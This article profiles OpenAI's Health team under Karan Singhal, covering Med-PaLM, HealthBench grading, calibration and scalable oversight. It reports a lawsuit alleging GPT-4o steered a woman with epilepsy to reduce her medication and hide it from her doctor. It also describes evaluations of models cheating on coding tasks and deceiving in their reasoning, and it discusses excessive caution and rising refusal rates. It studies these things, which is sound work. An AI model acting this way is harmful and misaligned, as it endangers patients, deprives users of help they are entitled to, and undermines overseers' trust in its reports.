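# OpenAI's Health Team under Karan Singhal

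## From Med-PaLM at Google to a health team at OpenAI

OpenAI's Health team, which most documents call Health AI, researches how the company's models answer medical questions. Its leader, Karan Singhal, is a computer scientist who helped lead Google's best-known medical AI project, then moved to OpenAI in 2024 and built the team. OpenAI mainly makes general models, but it had a practical reason for a health team, since people were already asking the general model about their health. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to Fierce Healthcare, which in mid-2026 called healthcare OpenAI's biggest and fastest-growing use.

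ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions. Developers then shape the model's behavior in post-training, including how long its answers are, when they express uncertainty, and when they recommend seeing a doctor. Much post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

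Singhal also ties the team to OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits all of humanity. In *Universal Medical Intelligence*, a 25 February 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he split that mission into building AGI, preventing its harms and making its benefits happen. He said health is one of the most tangible forms the benefits can take.

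### Singhal's route into medicine

Singhal earned two computer science degrees at Stanford, where he co-founded the university's first AI ethics class, and joined Google in September 2019, according to *Karan Singhal*, his entry in The Org's directory of company staff. His old Google Research staff profile, also titled *Karan Singhal*, lists him as the leader of two teams whose subjects included medical AI and federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place.

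Singhal began working on health full-time around 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. He said on the podcast that he had believed since his undergraduate years that AGI would matter a great deal and would probably arrive within his lifetime. He thought he could help its arrival go better by working on either safety or benefits, and healthcare seemed to him the most obvious benefit. He also thought language models could already do far more than the clinical world recognized, so his first aim was to get that world to take them seriously. His second was to make them reliable enough for medicine.

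Singhal told this story in 2026, when he led the team whose origins it explains, and some of it may be hindsight. But it fits the papers he wrote at Google, which discuss harmful answers at length even though the exam scores alone would have drawn press coverage.

### Med-PaLM

The first of those papers was *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi et al., 2022), which has thirty authors. A footnote lists Singhal, Shekoofeh Azizi and Tao Tu as equal contributors, making them joint first authors, and credits Alan Karthikesalingam and Vivek Natarajan with equal leadership. According to Google's profile of him, Singhal co-proposed and led the "Brain Moonshot", the internal project behind the paper.

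The researchers started from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Flan-PaLM, a version further trained to follow instructions. Neither was a medical model. Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with the previous best of 50.3%. Part of the gain came from having the model reason its way to an answer eleven times and using the most common answer, which raised the score from 60.3% to 67.6%.

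The 67.6% exam score belongs to Flan-PaLM, though people often attribute it to Med-PaLM. Google built Med-PaLM because Flan-PaLM's written answers to patients' questions were much worse than that score suggested. Clinicians judged that 29.7% of those answers could lead to harm.

The researchers fixed this without changing the model's parameters, because retraining a model that large takes a lot of computing power and medical examples were scarce. Five clinicians wrote ideal answers to consumer health questions and threw out any question that had no ideal answer, which left 40 examples. The researchers used these to learn a short string of numbers that goes at the start of every medical prompt, before the ordinary written instructions, sample answers and question. They called the method instruction prompt tuning, and Flan-PaLM with this prefix is Med-PaLM.

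A separate panel of nine clinicians then rated answers to 140 questions without knowing who or what had written them. Five lay people rated how helpful the answers were. The figures below come from the journal version, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*.

| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
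| agreed with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| contained inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| left out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| lay raters found helpful | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Tuning the model on forty examples brought its rate of possibly harmful answers down to the clinicians' level. But the rate of answers with wrong or inappropriate content rose slightly, to about thirteen times the clinicians' rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuning made the model's answers longer, so they leave out less but have more room for mistakes.

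The harm figures also deserve some caution. Only one clinician rated each answer, the paper calls the harm ratings subjective, and 5.9% of 140 questions is about eight answers. In the preprint, the figures were 5.8% for Med-PaLM and 6.5% for clinicians, so Med-PaLM's rate was higher than the clinicians' only in the published version. The data support little more than the claim that Med-PaLM was similar to clinicians on this measure, and the abstract concludes that the model "remains inferior to clinicians".

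One side experiment anticipated later work by Singhal's team at OpenAI. The researchers sampled 41 answers to each exam question from Flan-PaLM and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. When they withheld answers to the 45% of questions with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%, which showed that disagreement could help identify less reliable answers.

### Med-PaLM 2 and the model that caught it

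*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) followed five months after the preprint. This time Singhal, Tu, Juraj Gottweis and Rory Sayres share first authorship, and Azizi, Karthikesalingam and Natarajan share the credit for leadership.

Med-PaLM 2 used a newer base model, PaLM 2, and the researchers now fine-tuned the model itself on medical questions. Nearly all of the roughly 193,000 training examples were multiple-choice exam questions. Only 64 were consumer questions with written answers, but the researchers gave them a quarter of the weight in the training mix. They also replaced simple voting with a method called ensemble refinement. The model first writes eleven reasoned answers. It then receives the question and all eleven answers and writes an improved answer. It does this second step 33 times, and the most common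 result becomes the final answer.

The headline score on MedQA was 86.5%, about 19 points above the 67.2% that this paper reports for Med-PaLM. It came from a variant tuned only on MedQA. The version meant for answering patients scored 85.4%.

In a blind test, doctors also compared the model's long answers to 1,066 consumer questions with answers by physicians. They preferred Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine measures, including the likelihood of harm, and found that its answer better reflected medical consensus 72.9% of the time. The exception was again inaccurate or irrelevant content, where the physicians did better. On questions the researchers wrote to draw out harmful or biased answers, raters judged the risk of harm to be low in 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers, up from 79.4% for Med-PaLM.

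These preferences are weaker evidence than they seem. In the 140-question set, the median Med-PaLM 2 answer was 794 characters long and the median physician answer about 338, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have influenced the raters. The physicians wrote only one answer to each question, for an imagined lay reader, and could not ask follow-up questions. When raters scored answers one at a time on the smaller set, the gap between model and physician mostly disappeared.

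The paper's most relevant results for what came later are its comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4-base, a general model with no specific medical tuning. GPT-4-base scored 86.1% on MedQA, less than half a point behind Google's best medical variant and ahead of the version built for patients. It did so with only five worked examples and no voting or refinement. Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% under the same set-up. Within months GPT-4 was clearly ahead, scoring above 90% according to *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review of the field.

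Exams of this kind long ago stopped distinguishing good models from bad ones. Singhal said on the podcast that scores on every meaningful earlier benchmark had risen to 95% or more.

### One general model, with medicine inside it

Google has since cut its investment in Med-PaLM because AI developers now favour general-purpose models, Singhal told Business Insider in June 2026 (*OpenAI’s Karan Singhal on How He’s Driving ChatGPT Health Advancements*). His team at OpenAI builds medical data and medical tests into the training of the general models rather than maintaining a separate medical model alongside ChatGPT. He told Business Insider that the GPT-5 family was OpenAI's first to be trained for health at every stage of development.

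He gave his reasons in an interview that the Chinese outlet TMTPost covered on 30 October 2026 in *OpenAI健康板块负责人：AI医疗健康的上限和下限*. He argued that a general model keeps gaining from each advance in scale and reasoning, while a smaller model trained only for medicine would soon fall behind the frontier. In his view, specialised training inside a general model combines the advantages of both.

The Med-PaLM 2 paper had used almost the same words, "best of both worlds", for its own approach, and both approaches add medical training to a strong general model. But Med-PaLM was a separate version of Google's general model, so it didn't get later improvements to that model unless Google repeated the medical work on a new base. When medical training is part of the main model's development, every new general model includes it.

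Singhal's Google papers support him fairly well. Flan-PaLM's 67.6% beat a model trained exclusively on biomedical abstracts and papers by 17 points. Flan-PaLM was also 200 times larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of broad training from that of size, though size is a large part of what he means by the frontier. The near-tie with GPT-4-base is better evidence, because it puts a general model level with a heavily medically tuned one of the same generation. The papers also show why he would not leave out medical training. Flan-PaLM did well on the exam, but clinicians thought nearly a third of its answers could do harm.

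The case for specialised models rests mostly on things other than exam scores. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, attributes their development to the complexity of medical reasoning, which general techniques only partly handle. That argument has weakened as general models have improved. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which presents a purpose-built medical model, makes a stronger one. It argues that with Med-PaLM 2, transparency, tracing an answer to its source, running the system locally in a clinic and serving languages with little medical text all remained difficult. Improvements in general models do not automatically solve any of these problems. A hospital that has to keep its records on its own machines may reasonably prefer a weaker model that it controls.

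Another drawback of sharing one model is that its general habits also appear in its medical answers. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, drew criticism for agreeing too readily with users. TMTPost describes an October 2026 lawsuit in which the parents of a software engineer with epilepsy allege that GPT-4o guided her in reducing her medication and advised her to hide this from her doctor. She died in February 2026. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in earlier suits over the same model. GPT-4o predates the GPT-5 family, so the case doesn't test training for health at every stage, but it does show the harm that could result when a model with a general fault answers medical questions.

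### How the team came together

OpenAI appears never to have announced the founding of the Health team, so the date must be inferred from when Singhal arrived and what he did next. According to The Org, he left Google and joined OpenAI in April 2024. Business Insider reports that he arrived in the middle of 2024, when GPT-4o was already the flagship. The accounts conflict slightly, because OpenAI released GPT-4o in May. April is the only specific month on record and is probably right, and "the middle of 2024" is probably a reporter's approximation.

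At least one future team member, Rahul Arora, joined OpenAI before Singhal. He started in November 2023, according to his homepage, *Rahul K. Arora*. He had co-founded Alethea Medical, a Canadian digital health company, earned a doctorate in engineering science at Oxford, and led a group that tracked Covid-19 infection and immunity with the World Health Organization. His homepage doesn't mention what he worked on in his first months at OpenAI, so his start date isn't evidence that the company had a health team in 2023.

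Singhal told Business Insider that he felt a "responsibility" to improve the models' health answers when he joined. He began hiring health researchers and working with doctors, a group that grew to more than 200. The first doctors seem to have joined very early. In February 2026 he said that about 260 doctors had worked with the team for "roughly two years", which may be slightly longer than he had been at the company. A month earlier, he had told reporters that the groundwork for ChatGPT Health, the company's consumer health product, had also begun about two years before, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Both remarks plausibly refer to the spring or summer of 2024.

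The earliest public record of the team with a firm date is a LinkedIn post by Singhal from 28 October 2024. He was looking for research scientists and engineers to help widen access to health information, use health as a testbed for safety, and learn how to deploy AI where the stakes are high. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why OpenAI is hiring for healthcare jobs* reported on the post and the job listing, which already used the name Health AI. The pay was $295,000 to $440,000 a year, and applicants needed no background in healthcare. OpenAI was hiring for machine learning expertise and planned to rely on its doctors for medical knowledge. The team was initially part of Safety Systems, the organisation responsible for the safety of deployed models.

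Some of the early colleagues appear in the author list of HealthBench, the test the team made public in May 2025. Arora, who reproduces the list, comes first and Singhal last. Between them are Rebecca Soskin Hicks, Preston Bowman, Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, Foivos Tsimpourlas and others, including Jason Wei, who also co-wrote the first Med-PaLM paper. The list is only a rough guide to who was on the team, since such papers often include authors from elsewhere in a company.

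### Singhal's present role

Singhal now runs two teams. A copy of an earlier version of his homepage, *Karan Singhal*, mentions only Health AI, but in his newer Foresight Institute profile, also titled *Karan Singhal*, he writes that he leads "the Health AI and AGI Benefits teams". Fierce Healthcare calls him head of "Health AI and Artificial General Intelligence", which looks like a garbled reference to those two teams, since nothing else suggests that he runs all of OpenAI's AGI work.

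Two of the aims in Singhal's Foresight profile reach well beyond medicine, though the profile does not specify which team they belong to. They are to understand, measure and improve how models can be "broadly and persistently beneficial to humanity", and to scale AI's benefits across domains. His listed current interests include where more intelligence would do most for human wellbeing and how to speed up society's resilience to advanced AI. He says he faced a choice between safety and benefits as a student, and his job now covers some of both.

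Singhal does not run OpenAI's health business. Nate Gross, a physician who co-founded the doctors' network Doximity, leads healthcare strategy, and Ashley Alexander, formerly of Instagram, leads healthcare product. Both arrived in 2025, more than a year after Singhal. TMTPost still introduced him as OpenAI's head of health in its report of 30 October 2026. By then he was saying that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health.

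## What the team says it is for, and why it calls health a testbed for safety

When Singhal advertised for researchers in October 2024, he gave the team three aims: to widen access to medical expertise, to use health as a testbed for safety and alignment, and to learn how to deploy AI where mistakes have serious consequences. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act as people want, including in situations its developers did not foresee.

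In the interview that TMTPost covered in October 2026, Singhal illustrated the access aim with a patient who waits weeks or months to see a specialist, gets fifteen minutes, and remembers six more questions on the way out.

The deployment aim comes from a wider OpenAI policy. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AGI will arrive through a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Medicine is a demanding field in which to do this. Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that the deployment aim also includes partnerships and work with policymakers.

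On an earlier version of his homepage, Singhal wrote that the testbed was meant to "incentivize alignment research". OpenAI's job notice from the same period, *Research Scientist, Health AI*, asked for at least four years' experience with deep learning and language models, especially in practical alignment, and for techniques that OpenAI hoped would "generalize towards safe and beneficial AGI".

### What changed by 2026

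In February 2026 Singhal said the original goals no longer felt ambitious enough. He now described the mission as doing whatever it takes to make AGI good for the health of all humanity. OpenAI's 2026 job notice *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Health* gives a similar mission, to "ensure AGI improves health for all humanity". It divides the work into raising the floor of human health, by getting good medical knowledge to more patients and clinicians, and raising the ceiling, through new capabilities and scientific advances.

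The main addition is a more ambitious research goal. OpenAI now wants researchers who can build models that interpret years of a patient's records, tests and scans, make useful predictions and help make scientific discoveries. It also wants proof that AI improves people's health, not just impressive demonstrations.

Safety research is much less prominent in the new notice. OpenAI still lists reliability and calibration, and asks applicants to take safe deployment seriously. But it doesn't mention a testbed or scalable oversight, and it uses the word "alignment" only for a candidate's fit with the mission. By then the team had left Safety Systems. A separate group there works on scalable oversight, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight*.

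OpenAI's job notice *Full Stack Software Engineer, Health AI* still includes both the access aim and the promise to deploy AI responsibly in high-stakes domains. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *OpenAI's pay for 3 health tech jobs* that the company was still advertising for a "Researcher, health AI" in May 2026, so the new research notice probably dates from the middle of that year.

The safety aim seems to have moved rather than disappeared. According to his Foresight Institute profile, Singhal's wider aim is to "make models deeply beneficial". He and his colleagues pursued that aim in a paper published in June 2026, and one of its experiments directly tests the idea that health is a testbed for safety.

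### The argument for a testbed

Singhal made the case most fully in the February interview. When he joined OpenAI, he thought much of the most ambitious alignment research relied on toy settings or maths problems. He expected the research to improve in a setting with real problems, concrete feedback and a short-term reason to do the work.

Medicine offers all of these. An overconfident answer can hurt someone, doctors can judge whether it was overconfident, and OpenAI has a huge number of users who need better answers. The last step in the argument is that the methods should work in other fields. For example, a way to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisor would be useful in any field where models overtake experts.

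The weakness of health as a testbed is that feedback is slow and often missing. Coding is also a realistic setting, and a program passes or fails its tests within minutes. A patient may take months to recover, and often nobody finds out whether the advice helped, so researchers mostly rely on doctors' opinions of an answer. Medicine may still be a more relevant testbed than coding, because alignment has to deal with questions on which experts disagree and no automatic test exists.

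### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right.

Researchers used to measure this with multiple-choice questions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), including the letters A to D. If it gives B a probability of 80%, researchers can treat that as its confidence and, over many questions, compare its confidence with how often it is right. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, recalled a well-known OpenAI plot in which GPT-4 was much better calibrated before post-training than after.

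Singhal gave two reasons why this method no longer works well. One is that people now expect much more than a single letter as an answer. Advice about chest pain, for example, can be right about the cause but wrong about the urgency, so it has no single probability of being correct.

The other is that current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the probability of B is then close to 100%, even if the model would have reached C on another attempt. The model's real chance of answering B is

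P(B | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(B | question, r),

where the sum runs over every chain of reasoning r that the model might write. The old method captures only the last term, for the one chain it did write. Most of the uncertainty is in which chain that turns out to be, and there are far too many to add up.

Researchers can estimate the sum by asking the same question many times. Singhal's team uses a related measure, worst-of-N, which is the lowest score among repeated answers. But a model can give the same wrong answer twenty times, so consistency doesn't show that it is well calibrated. Researchers still need to know which answers are right, and whether the model expresses more doubt where it makes more mistakes.

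The team also wants models to put their uncertainty into words. Singhal's example was a patient with three to five possible treatments. A doctor might discuss only one to keep things simple, whereas a model could describe them all and explain where the evidence is limited. Doctors who review answers for OpenAI flag those that sound too confident, according to the company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*.

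### Supervising a model that knows more than the doctor

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their human supervisors at the task. Singhal said his team has faced it for some time, because models already beat doctors at some narrow tasks.

Suppose a doctor grades an answer about whether two drugs are safe together. If the answer relies on a new trial the doctor hasn't read, the doctor may mark it wrong, and reinforcement learning will teach the model to leave the trial out. If the answer contains an error too subtle for the doctor to notice, training will reinforce the error. Adding more doctors won't help if they all have the same gap in their knowledge.

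Singhal divides the problem in two. He calls one part "rater scaling", which means finding better ways to draw out the opinions and values of experts or other people. For example, an AI system could help with the critique. In the drug example, it could point the doctor to the disputed claim and supply the trial, so the doctor checks the evidence instead of grading from memory.

"Value oversight" means using a lot of computing power to train a model to hold the values its developers want, once they have some account of those values. Suppose doctors agree that a model should send people with dangerous chest pain to hospital without sending everyone who has heartburn. Value oversight would be the training that gets the model to do this reliably, including in conversations no doctor has graded.

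Singhal is fairly optimistic because judging an answer tends to be easier than producing one. He said a model can monitor even itself quite well, especially if the monitor can read the reasoning. But he conceded that nobody fully understands how this will scale when less capable models have to align more capable ones. Labenz had raised earlier research in which a strong model sometimes overrode its weaker teacher.

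Medicine is probably a good test of only part of this problem. When a doctor misgrades a model's answer about a drug, the model has usually made an honest mistake, while many alignment researchers worry most about a model that deliberately exploits what its supervisor can't catch. Singhal said that value oversight has come to look like "humdrum post-training". He sees that as good news because it keeps the research close to how companies build models.

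### A good doctor's character without the defensiveness

Because no set of rules covers every consultation, Singhal thinks the most important question in the very long term is whether a model is the kind that would do the right thing for the patient, clinician or researcher. This question matters more as models get access to more of people's medical records and take more actions for them.

Researchers often discuss this in terms of personas. A model trained on bulk text learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, from careful doctors to quacks, and post-training brings out one of them. Singhal wants post-training to keep the best parts of a persona and leave out the rest. His example of something to leave out was excessive caution where medicine has no clear consensus.

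Labenz had seen the problem during his son's cancer treatment. He found the hospital doctors reluctant to discuss hypotheticals or ideas without firm proof, while a doctor friend talked freely in private. A model with the character Singhal describes would discuss a promising but poorly tested treatment, be honest about the evidence, and help the parent raise it with the oncologist. Other alignment researchers have a similar goal. One target behaviour in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) is giving useful medical information with suitable caveats "rather than deflecting entirely to a clinician".

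Less caution has risks. In the GPT-4o lawsuit over the engineer with epilepsy, the parents complain that the model helped far too readily.

### Does training on health carry over?

The best public evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026), on which Singhal is last author. The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. The data was identical for 95% of the training. For the other 5%, one model got more of the standard data, and the other got health conversations with rewards for beneficial behaviour. The researchers then tested both models outside health.

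| Test (higher is better) | Standard training | With 5% health data | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% | Yes |
| Alignment questions | 94.0% | 98.3% | Yes |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% | No |

The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them by a statistically significant margin, and significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points. The researchers write in the paper's accompanying blog post that this transfer initially surprised them and partly inspired the project. OpenAI had earlier found the reverse effect, in which training on bad health data makes a model misbehave broadly.

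This supports the claim that good behaviour learned in medicine can spread, but it is much weaker evidence for choosing medicine over other fields. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on beneficial behaviour in many domains, excluding health and science, and it still improved on health evaluations. They did not compare health-only training with training on another single field, such as law, which could show whether health is an especially good testbed. They also did not test whether doctors' feedback, a large part of Singhal's case, caused the transfer.

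Their main experiment used all twelve domains, with conversations written by a language model to test fifteen traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The trained model beat its baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations, by an average of 9.1 points. The gain was only 3.6 points on the sixteen evaluations that used data from real use, so the overall average may overstate the difference users would notice. The published error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs.

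The training also made the model more cautious, raising its refusal rate from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where refusing is often right, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. But the added refusals in everyday chats move the model away from the character Singhal wants.

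The new character was harder to override. When the researchers told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health and mental health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. But both models responded about equally to a prompt for helpful medical advice.

### Safety research or product development?

Most of this work also makes ChatGPT a better product. OpenAI would want accurate, well-judged medical answers even if it had no interest in alignment, so a sceptic could say that "safety research" is just a flattering name for improving a popular feature. Results in the June paper lend this view some support. Training on beneficial traits raised the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 71.5% to 76.2%, and on a software engineering test from 23.4% to 30.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues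 present these gains as evidence that alignment need not reduce capability, but the gains also make it harder to distinguish the two.

As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten alignment and health evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. So the gains did not come simply from making the model more helpful in the usual sense.

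Singhal's broader reply is that OpenAI's mission includes both preventing harm and making benefits happen, so the team should do work that does both. Part of his original argument was also that the product incentive gives researchers a reason to solve alignment problems now. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* likewise describes safety as enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones.

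This is a good defence of doing the work, but it doesn't establish how much the work reduces the risks from more powerful AI. The harder test is how OpenAI acts when safety and popularity conflict, for instance if users prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know". Singhal described some commercial restraint in February, when he said OpenAI had no plans "right now" for ads in ChatGPT Health and would not train its foundation models on the health data that users connect to it. Those commitments protect users, but they give little evidence of whether OpenAI would continue alignment research that conflicted with the product.

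### "Support, not replace"

OpenAI's public wording about medicine is cautious. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) describes the product as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

The claims about performance are bolder. The Cognitive Revolution's show notes describe ChatGPT Health as having "attending-physician-level performance", the level of a fully qualified senior hospital doctor. Labenz held a similar view, based largely on his son's care. He found that the models agreed with the oncologist on almost everything, and he thought the doctors were right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. Singhal's own claims were narrower. He said models can outperform doctors in specific ways and that their text answers are "pretty good" outside subspecialties. But he also said people routinely tell him that ChatGPT spotted something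 several doctors had missed, which led to a diagnosis.

A very capable system can still leave decisions to a doctor, so there is no strict contradiction here. But the aim of improving access matters most for people who can't easily see a doctor, and for them ChatGPT may replace medical care, whatever OpenAI intends.

The evidence is also mixed. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* describes a study of 60 scenarios in which an early version of the consumer product missed about 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own physician advisers reviewed 6,924 conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians and rated 99.6% of answers safe and accurate. These results concern different products and different questions.

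Trials in clinics come closer to measuring what patients care about. OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic group, studied AI Consult, a tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes as they type their notes. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. Singhal described this on the podcast as an improvement in "diagnosis and treatment outcomes", but the reviewers counted errors in records, and EconoTimes notes that those figures don't measure how patients fared. In a later trial of AI Consult 2.0, which did measure this, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Failures were so rare in both groups that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

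## How doctors' judgement is turned into model behaviour

Singhal's team shapes how a model behaves by asking a large number of doctors to judge particular answers. The simplest alternative is for a few people to write rules. Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that such rules are easy to explain, but even an excellent principle like "do no harm" doesn't settle what to do in most cases. A few people writing rules would also struggle with questions on which doctors disagree.

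Some of these doctors are informal advisers who comment on strategy and research plans. A working group of about 260 compares answers, tries to provoke bad ones and looks for blind spots. Its members are in constant contact with the researchers over Slack. Doctors from this group tested ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for health professionals, in nine rounds over six months. A few close advisers combine the group's views and help the researchers turn them into tests and training data.

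By June 2026 doctors had reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers, according to OpenAI. The doctors cover 26 specialties and 60 countries, which helps when the right answer depends on where the patient lives. A persistent cough, for instance, is more likely to mean tuberculosis where the disease is common.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer a model produces in training, and doctors can't read them all. Instead, doctors write a rubric listing what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, and another model uses it to score the answers. The team's HealthBench is the best-known public example.

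### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. The 262 doctors who helped build it wrote more than 48,000 criteria, about ten per conversation. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% concern accuracy. The rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions. Global health is the largest theme, with 22% of the conversations, and emergency referrals make up just under 10%.

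Each criterion carries positive or negative points. The score for an answer is

score = points for all criteria the answer meets ÷ total positive points available.

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks what to do. Fever at that age needs urgent attention. An invented rubric might treat three possible answers like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
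|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says a doctor must see the baby today | +10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | +5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests waiting until tomorrow | −8 | No | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 18/18 = 100% | 13/18 = 72% | 0/18 = 0% |

Answer C contains useful information, but the dangerous advice cancels it out. An answer that only suggested waiting would score −44%. HealthBench averages scores across all conversations and reports a negative average as zero. So when GPT-4o scored 0% on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, it may still have met many of the criteria.

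### The worst answer out of several

A good average can hide an occasional dangerous answer. Suppose a model answers the parent's question five times and produces two answers like A, two like B and one like C. Its average score is 69%. The lower score of two answers picked at random averages 46%, and the lowest of all five is 0%. Worst-of-N shows this decline, which matters because most people ask only once and can't tell which answer they got.

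Singhal said that o3, OpenAI's strongest health model when HealthBench came out, did far better at its worst than GPT-4o did at its best. He suggested that people with a complicated case could generate several answers and have a model combine them. He thought one answer from a reasoning model was enough for most questions.

### Checking the grader against doctors

OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench. To check the grader, the company compared its verdicts with doctors' verdicts on whether the same answers met the same criteria. GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other, according to the technology site The Decoder. Singhal went further on the podcast, saying the grader did better than the average doctor.

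Doctors don't agree with each other much, though, so this is a fairly low bar. In OpenAI's study with Penda Health in Kenya, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), pairs of doctors reviewed the same patient notes for errors. The pairs scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In the same study, GPT-4.1 and o3 graded individual cases and agreed with doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with each other, but both models estimated a larger overall benefit from Penda's AI tool. The doctors found that it reduced treatment errors by 13%, while GPT-4.1 put the reduction at 22% and o3 at 19%. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A language model had already influenced the notes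 that the two models were grading. Korom and colleagues still think model graders could make studies like theirs much larger, provided doctors check a sample.

Training against a model grader carries a similar risk, because the trained model can learn what the grader scores highly as well as what doctors want. For example, it could learn to write longer answers, since these have more chances to meet a criterion about completeness.

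Scores can also change from one set-up to another. Inspect Evals used GPT-4o-mini as the grader on 250 of the conversations and got 50.5% for o3, compared with OpenAI's 60%. On 250 hard conversations, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% instead of 2%. Some of the difference may come from which conversations were sampled, but these gaps are a good reason not to compare HealthBench scores from different set-ups.

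### Scores since 2025

When HealthBench launched, o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 32%. Doctors who wrote answers without AI scored 13%. Doctors could improve on answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models, but with help from the April 2025 models they scored 48%, while those models alone scored 49%.

The 13% is a poor guide to how good the doctors were. A busy doctor might send the parent in the example two sentences telling them to go to hospital now, which could be excellent advice and still lose points for completeness. The comparison with assisted doctors is more informative because it suggests they had little left to add by the rubric's standards.

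On HealthBench Hard, OpenAI's best score rose from 32% at launch to about 40% in February 2026, when Singhal put competitors' models at around 20%. He said HealthBench was still far from saturated. However, in *InclusionMed* (November 2026), Nie, Tang and colleagues dropped HealthBench from their index of medical tests because it was bad at telling models apart. When they ran it on eight models of very different strength, the scores had a standard deviation of four points or less.

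By then OpenAI had released a harder test, *HealthBench Professional* (April 2026), which covers questions clinicians bring to ChatGPT about patients, paperwork and research. Three or more doctors wrote and revised the rubric for each of its 525 conversations, and the scoring adjusts for length. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside the ChatGPT for Clinicians product and 48.1 on its own, according to The Decoder. Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

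OpenAI chose conversations partly because they were hard for its own current models, which should, if anything, lower those models' scores relative to competitors'. The Clinicians product's 11-point gain is harder to interpret because the doctors wrote the test conversations in that same product. The Decoder questioned how much of the gain came from the clinical set-up and how much from the design of the test.

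Nie and colleagues reran the test on newer models. The table shows some of their results, along with results from PhysicianBench. In PhysicianBench, a model has to look things up, place orders and write notes in a simulated medical records system, and a case counts as a success only if every step is right.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Median of top ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
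| HealthBench Professional: patient communication | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| HealthBench Professional: clinical decisions | 63.6 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| HealthBench Professional: safety and ethics | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 48.8 |
| HealthBench Professional: medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 47.0 |
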